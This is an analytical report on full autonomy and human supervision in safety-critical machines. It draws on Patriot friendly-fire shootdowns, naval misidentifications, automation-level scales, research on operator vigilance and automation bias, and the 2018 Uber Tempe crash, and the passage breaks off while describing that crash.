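# Full autonomy in safety-critical robots: failures, limits and human supervision in the military, nuclear and energy sectors, and what they imply for driverless vehicles

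## What full autonomy means and how it differs from automation under supervision

Full autonomy means that a machine carries out a whole task, including handling its own failures, without needing a person to act. Armed forces, nuclear operators and energy companies have used machines that come close to this for decades, and driverless taxis now carry passengers on public roads. Most such machines still leave part of the work to a person, and some have a switch that changes how much. The Patriot air and missile defence system, which the US Army first fielded in 1984, fires in semi-automatic mode only if its operator authorises the engagement, but in automatic mode it fires unless the operator intervenes to halt it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Army air defence systems for more than 35 years, describes both modes in *Patriot Wars*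 (2017).

Changing the mode leaves the radar, missiles and crew the same but changes what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator of a semi-automatic battery is distracted or unsure, no missile is launched, and a real attack may get through. In automatic mode, the missile launches unless the operator intervenes, even if the computer has misclassified the target. Neither default is safe in every situation. The Army turned to the automatic mode because a ballistic missile engagement is, as Hawley explains, too complex and too short for a person to take part in each step. Use of that mode also contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft in 2003.

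### Control on the spot and from a distance

Automation is the broadest of the terms. Hawley applies it to any system controlled by mechanical or electronic devices that observe, process information, decide or supply effort in place of a person. This includes a thermostat and a Patriot battery in either semi-automatic or automatic mode. The term does not specify how much a person still does, so engineers use narrower ones. A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve a given action before the machine takes it, as in the semi-automatic Patriot. It has a human on the loop if the machine acts by itself unless a person stops it, as in the automatic Patriot.

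Supervisory control is a whole job in which a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and steps in when necessary. In the late 1970s, for example, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a mechanical arm that an operator could teach to unscrew a nut. The operator placed the gripper on the nut, recorded the position and entered commands to grip, turn through 180 degrees, pull and check the force. If the force stayed above a limit, the nut was still on the bolt and the arm turned it again. Control returned to the operator once the nut came free, or sooner if the operator pulled on the control stick. Hawley treats "on the loop" as another name for supervisory control, but a supervisor can be on the loop for some actions and in the loop for others. A control-room crew might let software run the pumps unless somebody objects, but require its own approval before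 a particular valve opens. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

Full autonomy removes the need for a supervisor. Hawley's definition is stricter, because he reserves "autonomy" for systems in which people cannot intervene. By that definition, a driverless taxi with a stop button for its passenger would not be autonomous. It seems more useful to ask whether safety depends on somebody pressing the button. In *Robotic Supervised Autonomy*, Li (2019) argues that people supervise all real work, and dangerous work most closely, so autonomy in practice is always supervised. This is true of institutions, since a taxi company watches its fleet and a regulator can order the vehicles off the road. But this oversight works over hours or weeks, and a machine that needs an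 inspector once a month is very different from one that needs a person within four seconds.

A robot operated from a distance is not necessarily autonomous. In teleoperation, a person steers the machine continuously from elsewhere, usually through cameras and hand controls, and the machine may make no decisions at all. A bomb-disposal robot with nobody near it can therefore have less automation than a family car with adaptive cruise control. In remote assistance, a distant person answers questions or suggests a path, but the machine controls its own motion. If a driverless taxi stops behind a parked lorry, for example, an assistant might confirm that it may go round, while the taxi's software would still steer, brake and check for oncoming cars. If the radio link fails, a teleoperated machine has nobody steering it, whereas a remotely assisted one loses advice but still controls its own motion.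 SAE International, the engineering society that publishes the standard levels of driving automation, added separate terms for remote assistance and remote driving in 2021. The chair of the responsible committee called this one of the more important changes in an interview the society published, *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021).

### Scales of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed the best-known general scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. Its ten levels describe how a person and a computer can divide a single decision. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer works out the options and, towards the top of that range, recommends one, but the person decides what to do. At level 5 the computer carries out its chosen action if the person approves. At level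 6 it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. At levels 7 to 9 the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ only in how much the person learns about it afterwards. At level 10 the computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

Switching the Patriot from semi-automatic to automatic mode moves it roughly from level 5 to level 6 on the ten-level scale. The practical change can be larger, because the usefulness of a veto depends on how much time and understanding the operator has. If the missile launches before the operator has made sense of the display, the battery is working at level 7, whatever its designers intended. Hawley similarly considers an automated system with a poorly trained crew to be fully automated in effect.

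The scale also ranks only authority over a decision and does not cover what happens when something breaks. A level 10 computer that overrides its operator and then stalls at the first sensor fault has complete authority but is far from fully autonomous.

The levels of driving automation close this gap because they account for failure. They run from 0 to 5, and the current edition is *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), published jointly by SAE and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A level depends on who performs the driving task and who performs the "fallback" when the system cannot continue. The driving task covers steering, braking, accelerating and responding to the road in real time, but not choosing the destination. At levels 1 and 2, the system does part of the driving task, and a human driver does the rest and supervises.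 From level 3 upwards, the system does the whole task while engaged.

At Level 3, a person need not watch the road but must be ready to drive. According to the list of duties reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, this person must respond in good time to a request to intervene, notice vehicle failures that affect the driving, and determine whether and how to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state that a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue. One ISO/SAE example is a traffic-jam feature for motorways, which needs a human driver again once the traffic clears. The system may also alert the driver to resume driving in a snowstorm, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. If nobody responds, the vehicle may use a cruder response, such as stopping in its lane.

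At level 4 the system reaches the minimal risk condition by itself, even after a catastrophic event such as a complete power failure, but only within stated limits, such as one district of a city. People still choose the destination, check that the vehicle is fit for service and send it out, and a remote assistant may help it past an obstacle. Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the system can drive. ISO/SAE give the example of an owner who sends a car to an airport to collect several relatives and bring them home, all as passengers.

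Full autonomy therefore begins at level 4. A level 4 taxi needs nobody to take over the driving inside its district, whereas safety at level 3 can depend on a person who was doing something else a moment earlier. The levels describe the role that designers assign to a person, not what the person does, which limits any argument based on them. In ISO/SAE's example, a driver who stops monitoring the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver, and the level stays at 1.

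### A function in an environment

Levels of autonomy apply to individual tasks rather than to whole machines. A military drone, for example, can be fully autonomous in landing while its weapons remain entirely under human control. Landing is better suited to autonomy because the drone's operators know exactly where the runway is, its instruments measure height and speed directly, and it can climb away and try again after a bad approach. Choosing a target depends on context that the sensors may not capture, and nobody can take back a shot. Even autonomy in landing has limits, since software that works on a surveyed runway may fail on the moving deck of a ship.

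SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) applies the same principle to cars. It assigns an automation level to the feature engaged at a given moment, so one car can have a level 2 feature for the motorway and a level 4 feature for parking. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Truck and Bus Automated Vehicle Systems* (2025) repeats the rule for lorries and buses. ISO/SAE also list "autonomous", "self-driving" and "unmanned" among deprecated terms.

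A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the engagement logic in the Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, in more cluttered and ambiguous airspace, where, Hawley writes, a track is considerably more likely to be misidentified. That logic was reasonable for Safeguard, but in Patriot it became what Hawley calls "brittle", unable to handle unusual or ambiguous situations reliably.

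Engineers specify a system's operational design domain, which is the set of place, speed, weather and traffic conditions in which it is designed to operate. A shuttle bus might be designed to run only on one university campus, in daylight, below 25 kilometres an hour and without snow. A claim that the shuttle is autonomous means little unless it includes these conditions.

### The vocabulary of safety

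A safe state is a condition that a system can enter after a fault and in which it causes no further harm. Many factory robots can reach one by cutting power to the motors and locking the brakes, which holds the arm in place. An airliner has no safe state until it lands. A car is somewhere between the two. It can stop, but another vehicle can still run into it, so "minimal risk condition" is an accurate term for the state it can reach.

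A safety function is an action that people rely on to prevent a specific harm, such as inserting control rods to shut down a nuclear reactor. Its probability of failure on demand is the chance that it does not work when needed. If that probability is one in a thousand, a shutdown function would fail on average once in every thousand emergencies. An independent safety monitor is a simple, separately verified device that overrides a complex controller when the system is about to cross a limit. One example is a switch that cuts the power to a crane before its load reaches a wall, however complex the crane's software is. Such devices often act without human approval, even in plants where people make nearly every other decision.

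A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) describes the safety case as the basis of the regulation. According to a summary of one of the underlying proposals in *ADS* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), a manufacturer must show that its system can safely perform the entire driving task, validate it in simulation, on test tracks and in real traffic, and keep monitoring it after deployment. The framework does not cover driver-assistance systems (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*), so a manufacturer cannot rely on an attentive driver to make up for gaps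 in its safety case.

### What the historical record can support

Air defence, nuclear plants and energy installations have a longer record of automation than road vehicles. The Patriot missile system has been in service since 1984, and nuclear laboratories were handling radioactive material with remote manipulators well before that. Failures in these sectors can kill many people or contaminate land, so operators have strong reasons to learn where automation fails, and governments investigate serious accidents. After the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, the US Army convened a board of inquiry, and a general asked the Army Research Laboratory to assess the human factors.

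Hawley wonders whether the proponents of self-driving cars are unaware of this history or think that better technology has made it irrelevant. The second view has some merit, because sensors and software have changed a great deal since 2003, and an old radar's mistake is weak evidence about a modern perception system. But human attention has not changed in the same way, so findings about what people can and cannot do alongside an automated machine should apply to cars more reliably than findings about how well a particular machine recognised an object.

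The record also contains less solid evidence than its length suggests. Armed forces keep much of their test data and many of their near misses secret. Hawley mentions "close calls" with friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, but he relies on anecdotal reports. He says similar incidents still occur in operational tests but gives no figures. He calls his account a mostly personal story. He was well placed to observe what followed, but he is not a neutral witness, because he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992.

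Accidents are also few, so their rates are uncertain. Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in the 2003 war, two of them (18 per cent) against friendly aircraft. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 2 to 52 per cent, and even that assumes the engagements were independent.

The most serious gap in the evidence is that nobody has a count of the accidents that supervision prevented. When an operator stops a wrong engagement or cancels a wrong valve command, no accident happens and there may be no inquiry. Suppose a machine makes 100 dangerous errors and its supervisors catch 98. Investigators see only two accidents, each involving a confused or inattentive person. If the machine instead makes only two errors and the supervisors miss both, investigators see the same two accidents, even though supervision caught 98% of the errors in the first case and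 none in the second.

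## How automatic air defence shot down friendly aircraft

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew, and an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery. In the same weeks, Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it protected. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

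### From radar track to impact

A Patriot battery finds objects with a phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically. Successive returns from one object form a track, from which the computer estimates height, speed and direction. It then classifies the track as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions. The computer compares the flight profile with stored criteria and has no picture of the object, so an aircraft that descends at the right speed and angle can meet the criteria for a missile.

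The battery also queries the object by radio. Friendly aircraft carry a transponder that answers with a code, as part of a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but no answer is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because the transponder may be broken. Patriot's computer still counts the lack of an answer among the signs of a hostile missile.

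The next step is the decision to engage. The crew, in a van called the engagement control station, see the classified track as a symbol on a screen. They are supposed to check it against outside information, such as reports from battalion headquarters. The battery's mode determines whether it needs their approval to fire. A launcher must also be in ready status. In standby it does not fire, even if the battery is in automatic mode.

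After launch, the interceptor flies towards a point calculated by the computer, and the battery can correct its course by radio, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. The crew can still abort the interception in flight. As the interceptor nears its target, its own radar takes over the tracking. This radar cannot check whether the original decision was right, and it may home in on a different object from the one the battery was following.

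### Safeguard's task and Patriot's

Patriot's automatic engagement logic came from Safeguard, which was designed to intercept the first warheads of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Friendly aircraft do not fly there, and a warhead that got through could destroy a city, so it made sense for the computer to run the battle once someone had authorised it to start. But friendly aircraft cross Patriot's airspace all day, and a mistaken shot can kill people on the battery's own side. Patriot's automatic mode nevertheless remained all-or-nothing, like Safeguard's. Hawley writes that it gave the crew few points at which they could influence an engagement without switching the automation off.

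The Army recognised the problem when it first fielded Patriot, and told crews not to use the automatic mode. The designers had included the mode because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War situations. From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Hawley says the Army came out of that war overconfident in the system and then reduced the training and experience of its crews.

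In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of human-factors work on the system, Hawley (2007) found that a series of Army operational tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying tracks. Software upgrades did not fully correct the fault, and information about it did not reach operator training. The developers assumed that operators would catch such errors, but nobody tested whether they could.

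### The Tornado, the F/A-18 and the F-16

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was a little below 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the aircraft displayed as an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards them. Their identification friend or foe (IFF) query got no reply. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and the Patriot missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

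The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, lists several contributory causes. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

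The Tornado's transponder also had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked the encrypted form of IFF, called Mode 4, before the engines started and found it working, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any query during the mission. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. The missile battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used, and the inquiry judged that this made the accident more likely.

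The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture. The Ministry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked apart from its headquarters, not that it ran without people.

The crew had about one minute according to the Ministry of Defence, but less than ten seconds according to Hawley. Only the longer time might have allowed a call to the neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a delay would probably have saved the aircraft, since the Tornado's flight path was about to change and the computer would then have reclassified it. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and to recognise generic threats, with little attention to false alarms. FlightGlobal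 adds that the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks, and that the battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before.

According to the British account, the crew launched the missile. US Central Command likewise concluded that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Tornado case is therefore evidence that people accepted a machine's wrong classification, rather than a clear example of a launch without human involvement.

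After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so units left their batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers in standby. On 2 April two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi ballistic missile to their command centre. According to Hawley, there was no missile, and radar interference had produced a false track. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare for a possible engagement, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the words had the effect of an order to fire. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported from the official investigation that two interceptors were launched. The seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found an F/A-18 instead. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

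Other accounts of this case differ from Hawley's on two points. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported Central Command's conclusion that operators at both batteries and the command centre had mistaken the jet itself for a missile. A 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, which Brookings quotes, states that the Patriot recommended firing and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". If that is correct, a person in the loop approved the shot, whereas in Hawley's account the launch needed no approval beyond an order that the director did not intend as permission to fire.

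The remedy also depends on whether the track was false. Better transponders might save an aircraft that the computer has misclassified, but a false track has no object behind it to answer an IFF query. Preventing that error requires comparing the track with data from other sensors. In this case two batteries reported a missile, so agreement between Patriot units was not enough.

An Army board later recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the interceptors in flight. Hawley considers this unfair and an example of hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

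In the third incident, two days after the Tornado was lost, an F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had targeted the aircraft, assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired a missile at what turned out to be a Patriot battery. A press account in the AI Incident Database bases its description of the attack on Robert Riggs, a television reporter who was with the battery. Riggs also said that operators had been seeing spurious ballistic missiles on their screens and wondering whether they were real. In the F-16 case, the pilot made the wrong identification, with even less information than the Patriot crews had.

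### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success overall but identified three weaknesses behind these incidents. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft could not reliably share and match their tracks, so a battery might be "very much alone". The operating protocol was also largely automatic, and crews were trained to trust the software. A heavy missile attack would require such a protocol, but in 30 days of war the batteries engaged nine missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

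Because friendly sorties far outnumbered real missiles, two false engagements in 41,000 sorties, or about 5 in 100,000, made up 18 per cent of Patriot's 11 engagements. If each of F friendly sorties has a probability f of drawing a false engagement, and the batteries engage M real missiles, the expected number of false engagements is f × F. The false share of all engagements is roughly (f × F) / (f × F + M). The table keeps F at 41,000 and f at 2 in 41,000, and varies M.

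| Incoming missiles engaged | False engagements | False share of all engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| 9, as in 2003 | 2 | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| 90 | 2 | 2 of 92 (2.2%) |
| 900 | 2 | 2 of 902 (0.2%) |

The machine's accuracy is the same in every row. A crew facing 900 missiles would be right to trust almost every hostile track, and stopping to check each one could lead to many deaths. When there are only nine missiles among 41,000 friendly sorties, the crew has good reason to doubt a hostile track, particularly one that appears where coalition aircraft are returning to base. The error rate per sortie would then have to be about 22 times lower than it was to bring the false share of hostile tracks down to 1 per cent.

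Good results in one environment can mislead when a system moves to another. A test in which Patriot intercepts nine missiles out of nine shows how well it detects missiles, but not how often it fires at friendly aircraft, which depends on how many are present and how closely they resemble the target. Safeguard's designers could largely ignore friendly traffic, and an army preparing for massed missile attack could accept a few errors. Neither assumption held in 2003, even though the Patriot batteries were doing the missile defence the Army had sent them to do.

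The calculation simplifies by holding the error rate fixed. Under a real attack by 900 missiles, crews would be busier and debris might clutter the radar, so errors could increase. The number of sorties is also only a rough measure of exposure. The Defense Science Board pointed out that about 60 Patriot fire units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so the error rate per observation was far lower than 5 in 100,000. If Hawley is right about the false track, the F/A-18 shootdown fits the model less well than the Tornado shootdown. Interference between radars could produce such tracks in an empty sky, and the density of friendly aircraft would then mainly affect the chance that an interceptor hit one.

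Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reported that crews and commanders chose not to fire at six other Iraqi missiles because of where the missiles were going to land. Predicting where a ballistic missile will land is a much better-defined problem than deciding whether an object that sends no identification signal is friendly.

### USS Vincennes and decisions made by people

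In a deadlier case fifteen years before the Patriot incidents, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles and can track many targets at once, but the captain made the decision to fire.

According to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), the US loosened its rules of engagement in the region after an Iraqi jet's missiles killed 37 sailors on the frigate USS Stark in May 1987. The Stark had observed the jet for an hour without engaging it. Commanders knew that they had to protect their ships first. When Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. Its operators connected the aircraft with the fight, took it for an Iranian F-14 heading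 straight for them, and received no reply to their radio warnings.

The Pentagon's investigation found that the ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing on a normal commercial route and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members had reported that it was descending towards the ship. Aegis had tracked the aircraft correctly, and the people interpreting the data under stress made the mistake. With the Tornado, the computer misclassified the aircraft and the crew did not correct the error.

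The Vincennes case shows that leaving the decision to a person does not by itself prevent a wrong engagement, though it is not evidence that a fully automatic ship would not have shot down the airliner. Software would not have misread the airliner's climb as a descent, but it would still have needed a rule for unidentified aircraft that approach a warship and ignore warnings. Under a rule written soon after the attack on the Stark, the system might well have fired too.

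Bode and Watts argue that officials tend to blame human error in such cases because that is easier than questioning the automation around the operator. Their argument is strong for the Patriot incidents, where operators had little time and worked in a culture that discouraged doubt. It is weaker for the Vincennes, where correct data were available, although a captain in a gun battle depends on what the crew reports. These cases are far from enough to justify Bode and Watts's main recommendation, new international law requiring meaningful human control.

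A more recent naval case resembles both. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One hit a jet, whose crew ejected, and the other missed. The jets had been mistaken for incoming missiles, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the Navy investigation's finding that the commanding officer "had low situational awareness" and that the team in the ship's command centre could not help restore it.

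In every case, human or automatic, the crew expected an attack, had little time and lacked information that a person or instrument nearby had. Better communication links and working transponders would have helped whether a person or a machine had authority to fire. The cases cannot show whether people or machines are more likely to fire on friendly aircraft, because that would require knowing how many each correctly left alone.

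The F/A-18 incident supports the narrower conclusion that adding a person to an automatic system can create a new hazard. Commanders introduced the standby rule after the Tornado was shot down to give people more control, but under it an order meant only to prepare the system could launch a missile. A separate command to fire would have avoided that ambiguity.

### What changed after 2003

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled the Army's Patriot units, barred them from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that the restriction in effect took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a battery can obtain permission. No more missiles came and no Patriot fired again in that campaign, so it was never tested against a real attack. Hawley reported in 2017 that the Air Force still held engagement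 authority.

The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When it is on, operators must explicitly consent before the system engages a track. This gives them the second look that commanders had wanted from the standby rule, while keeping launchers ready.

The Army also restricted the automatic mode by type of target. Brookings reports that the Army's manual allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, "to reduce the risk of fratricide". Crews may use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and they usually choose automatic. This rule would not have protected either aircraft in 2003, because it depends on the computer classifying the target correctly. The computer had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile and had reported a ballistic missile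 before the F/A-18 was hit, and the rule allows automatic engagement of both types. Weapon Safe and the Air Force's authority do not have this weakness, but they take time.

The British Tornado inquiry recommended a cockpit warning that covers every type of IFF failure and a check of each aircraft's transponder after take-off. The Defense Science Board proposed safe corridors for returning aircraft. These measures reduce the number of friendly aircraft that look hostile, whatever mode the battery is in.

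Training changed less than the equipment. Instructors added scenarios based on the 2003 incidents and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley says that the courses did not become much longer, and that soldiers still moved to other posts before they became proficient. The Army's board of inquiry had concluded that crews with so little training should not be operating such a lethal weapon.

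In 2006 the Army ran an early trial of the changes, testing new Patriot software together with a fire coordination centre, a larger command post meant to take engagement decisions away from the isolated crew in the van. Hawley, whose team evaluated the human side of the test, reports that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent", as were the conditions leading to them, such as lost tracks and broken network connections. The test unit had not met its training objectives, so the result is poor evidence of how a well-trained crew would have done with the new design. Hawley was still reporting errors from tests in 2017, and they occurred particularly when events departed from the script and crews met situations they had not practised.

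Automatic air defence shot down friendly aircraft partly because it is hard to keep operators alert and informed during long quiet periods. This problem affects control rooms as much as missile batteries.

### Recent use of Patriot

Patriot has seen far more combat since 2022 than it did in 2003, but the public record adds little evidence about its automatic mode. In Ukraine, crews have used it against aircraft as well as missiles. *U.S. Army Officer Confirms Russian A-50 Radar Jet Was Shot Down* (Newdick, 2024) reports an American colonel's account of how a Ukrainian crew planned an ambush of a Russian radar aircraft. Because the crew had chosen their target in advance, their success does not show how well the computer classifies unknown tracks. Reports have blamed friendly fire for the loss of several Ukrainian F-16s, but official investigations have not confirmed this, according to Newsbomb's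 *Το «κακό συνήθειο» με τις καταρρίψεις από φίλια πυρά* (2026).

During the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, CENTCOM announced on 2 March in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six aircrew ejected safely. Kuwait operates Patriot batteries, the system involved in the 2003 shootdowns, but CENTCOM did not name the weapon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who believe at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. Congressional Research Service data list all three aircraft as friendly-fire losses, according to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026). If the suspicion about the fighter is correct, people misidentified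 the aircraft, as in the Vincennes and Gettysburg cases, and the incident adds nothing to the evidence on Patriot.

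## Why a person watching a machine often fails to step in

After the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the US Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment. In an email that Hawley quotes, he described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In that minute a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide to overrule the machine and act in time. Failing at any one step lets the error through. If a supervisor managed each step nine times out of ten, and the steps were independent, all four would succeed about 66 per cent of the time.

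### Noticing, understanding, deciding and acting

People are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps for two hours, and to respond whenever it made a double jump, which it did 12 times in each half-hour. The volunteers missed about 15 per cent of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25 per cent in each later one. Real faults are usually far rarer than 24 an hour, though they may also be easier to see. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) cites later research that found even highly motivated operators can sustain effective visual attention for only about half an hour when little is happening. Designers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but a person can write down a reading without thinking about what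 it means.

An operator who notices a problem must then work out what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Psychologists call this knowledge situation awareness. People who control a machine by hand pick up much of it from the task itself, whereas a supervisor has to reconstruct it from displays. The crew of Air France Flight 447 had to do so over the Atlantic in 2009, after ice on the aircraft made its speed readings inconsistent and the autopilot switched off. The crew's responses stalled the aircraft, and a flurry of alerts made the stall very hard to recognise, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024).

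Over-trust can stop a person from intervening. Kahn and colleagues define automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, sometimes despite contrary evidence. It leads to errors of omission, when a person does nothing because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, when a person follows the machine's wrong advice, as the crew that fired on the Tornado did. Knowing the technology well does not prevent over-trust. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tested the company's Autopilot, which needs constant supervision, and admitted in an email that he had driven past motorway exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

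Finally, the supervisor has to act, but people who rarely control a machine lose some of their skill and need time to get back into the task. In a 2017 driving-simulator experiment, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had 26 people travel along a motorway at 70 mph in an automated car, with and without something to read, and asked them at intervals to take over. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The median was about four and a half seconds without reading and six seconds with it. At 70 mph, a car travels nearly 190 metres in six seconds. The handovers were not urgent, so the experiment did not test how fast drivers can take over in an emergency. But response times varied widely between drivers, and a car that relies on its driver has to allow for the slow ones.

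### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operators instead of eliminating them. In her account, the designer sees people as unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator must then monitor the automated system and do the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are likely to be difficult, because anything simple and predictable has already been automated.

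Automation also removes the practice that would prepare a person for those tasks. An operator who controls a boiler by hand every day learns how it responds to small changes. After some years of monitoring an automatic controller, the same operator may be out of practice, and is most likely to have to take over when the boiler is behaving strangely. A person also cannot reliably check a computer's decisions as they are made if the computer took over because it could weigh more variables or work faster. The main irony is that the more advanced a control system is, Bainbridge wrote, "the more crucial may be the contribution of the human operator". A plant that almost never needs manual intervention may need to spend the most on training for it.

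Hawley and colleagues add that the leftover tasks may not form a coherent job. An operator who handles three unrelated fragments of a process has trouble building a mental model of it, which they need when the automation fails. One remedy they describe is adaptive automation, in which functions shift between the person and the computer during operation. They cite a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which this produced better performance than a fixed division of work. Simulator sessions also help, but Hawley points out that instructors find it difficult to train people for the extreme situations where skilled intervention matters.

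Bainbridge's argument explains why operators may handle failures badly, but automation does not necessarily make a system less safe overall, since failures may also become much rarer. Flying has become safer with automation, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, even though pilots now have fewer chances to practise controlling an aircraft in complicated situations.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing the car's software with one employee, the safety driver, behind the wheel. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates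 transport accidents.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. For more than four seconds, the software did not predict that she would cross in front of the car.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere (stationary) |
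| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or nowhere, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified an object, it discarded the record of where the object had been, so it kept treating Herzberg as a new object with no history of movement across the road. The software also used an object's class to predict its path. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had tracked that person consistently as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

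With 1.5 seconds left, the car planned to steer round her. At 1.2 seconds it could no longer do so, and the software detected an emergency. It then held back any braking for one second. Uber had introduced this delay, called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the car did not alert the driver when the delay began.

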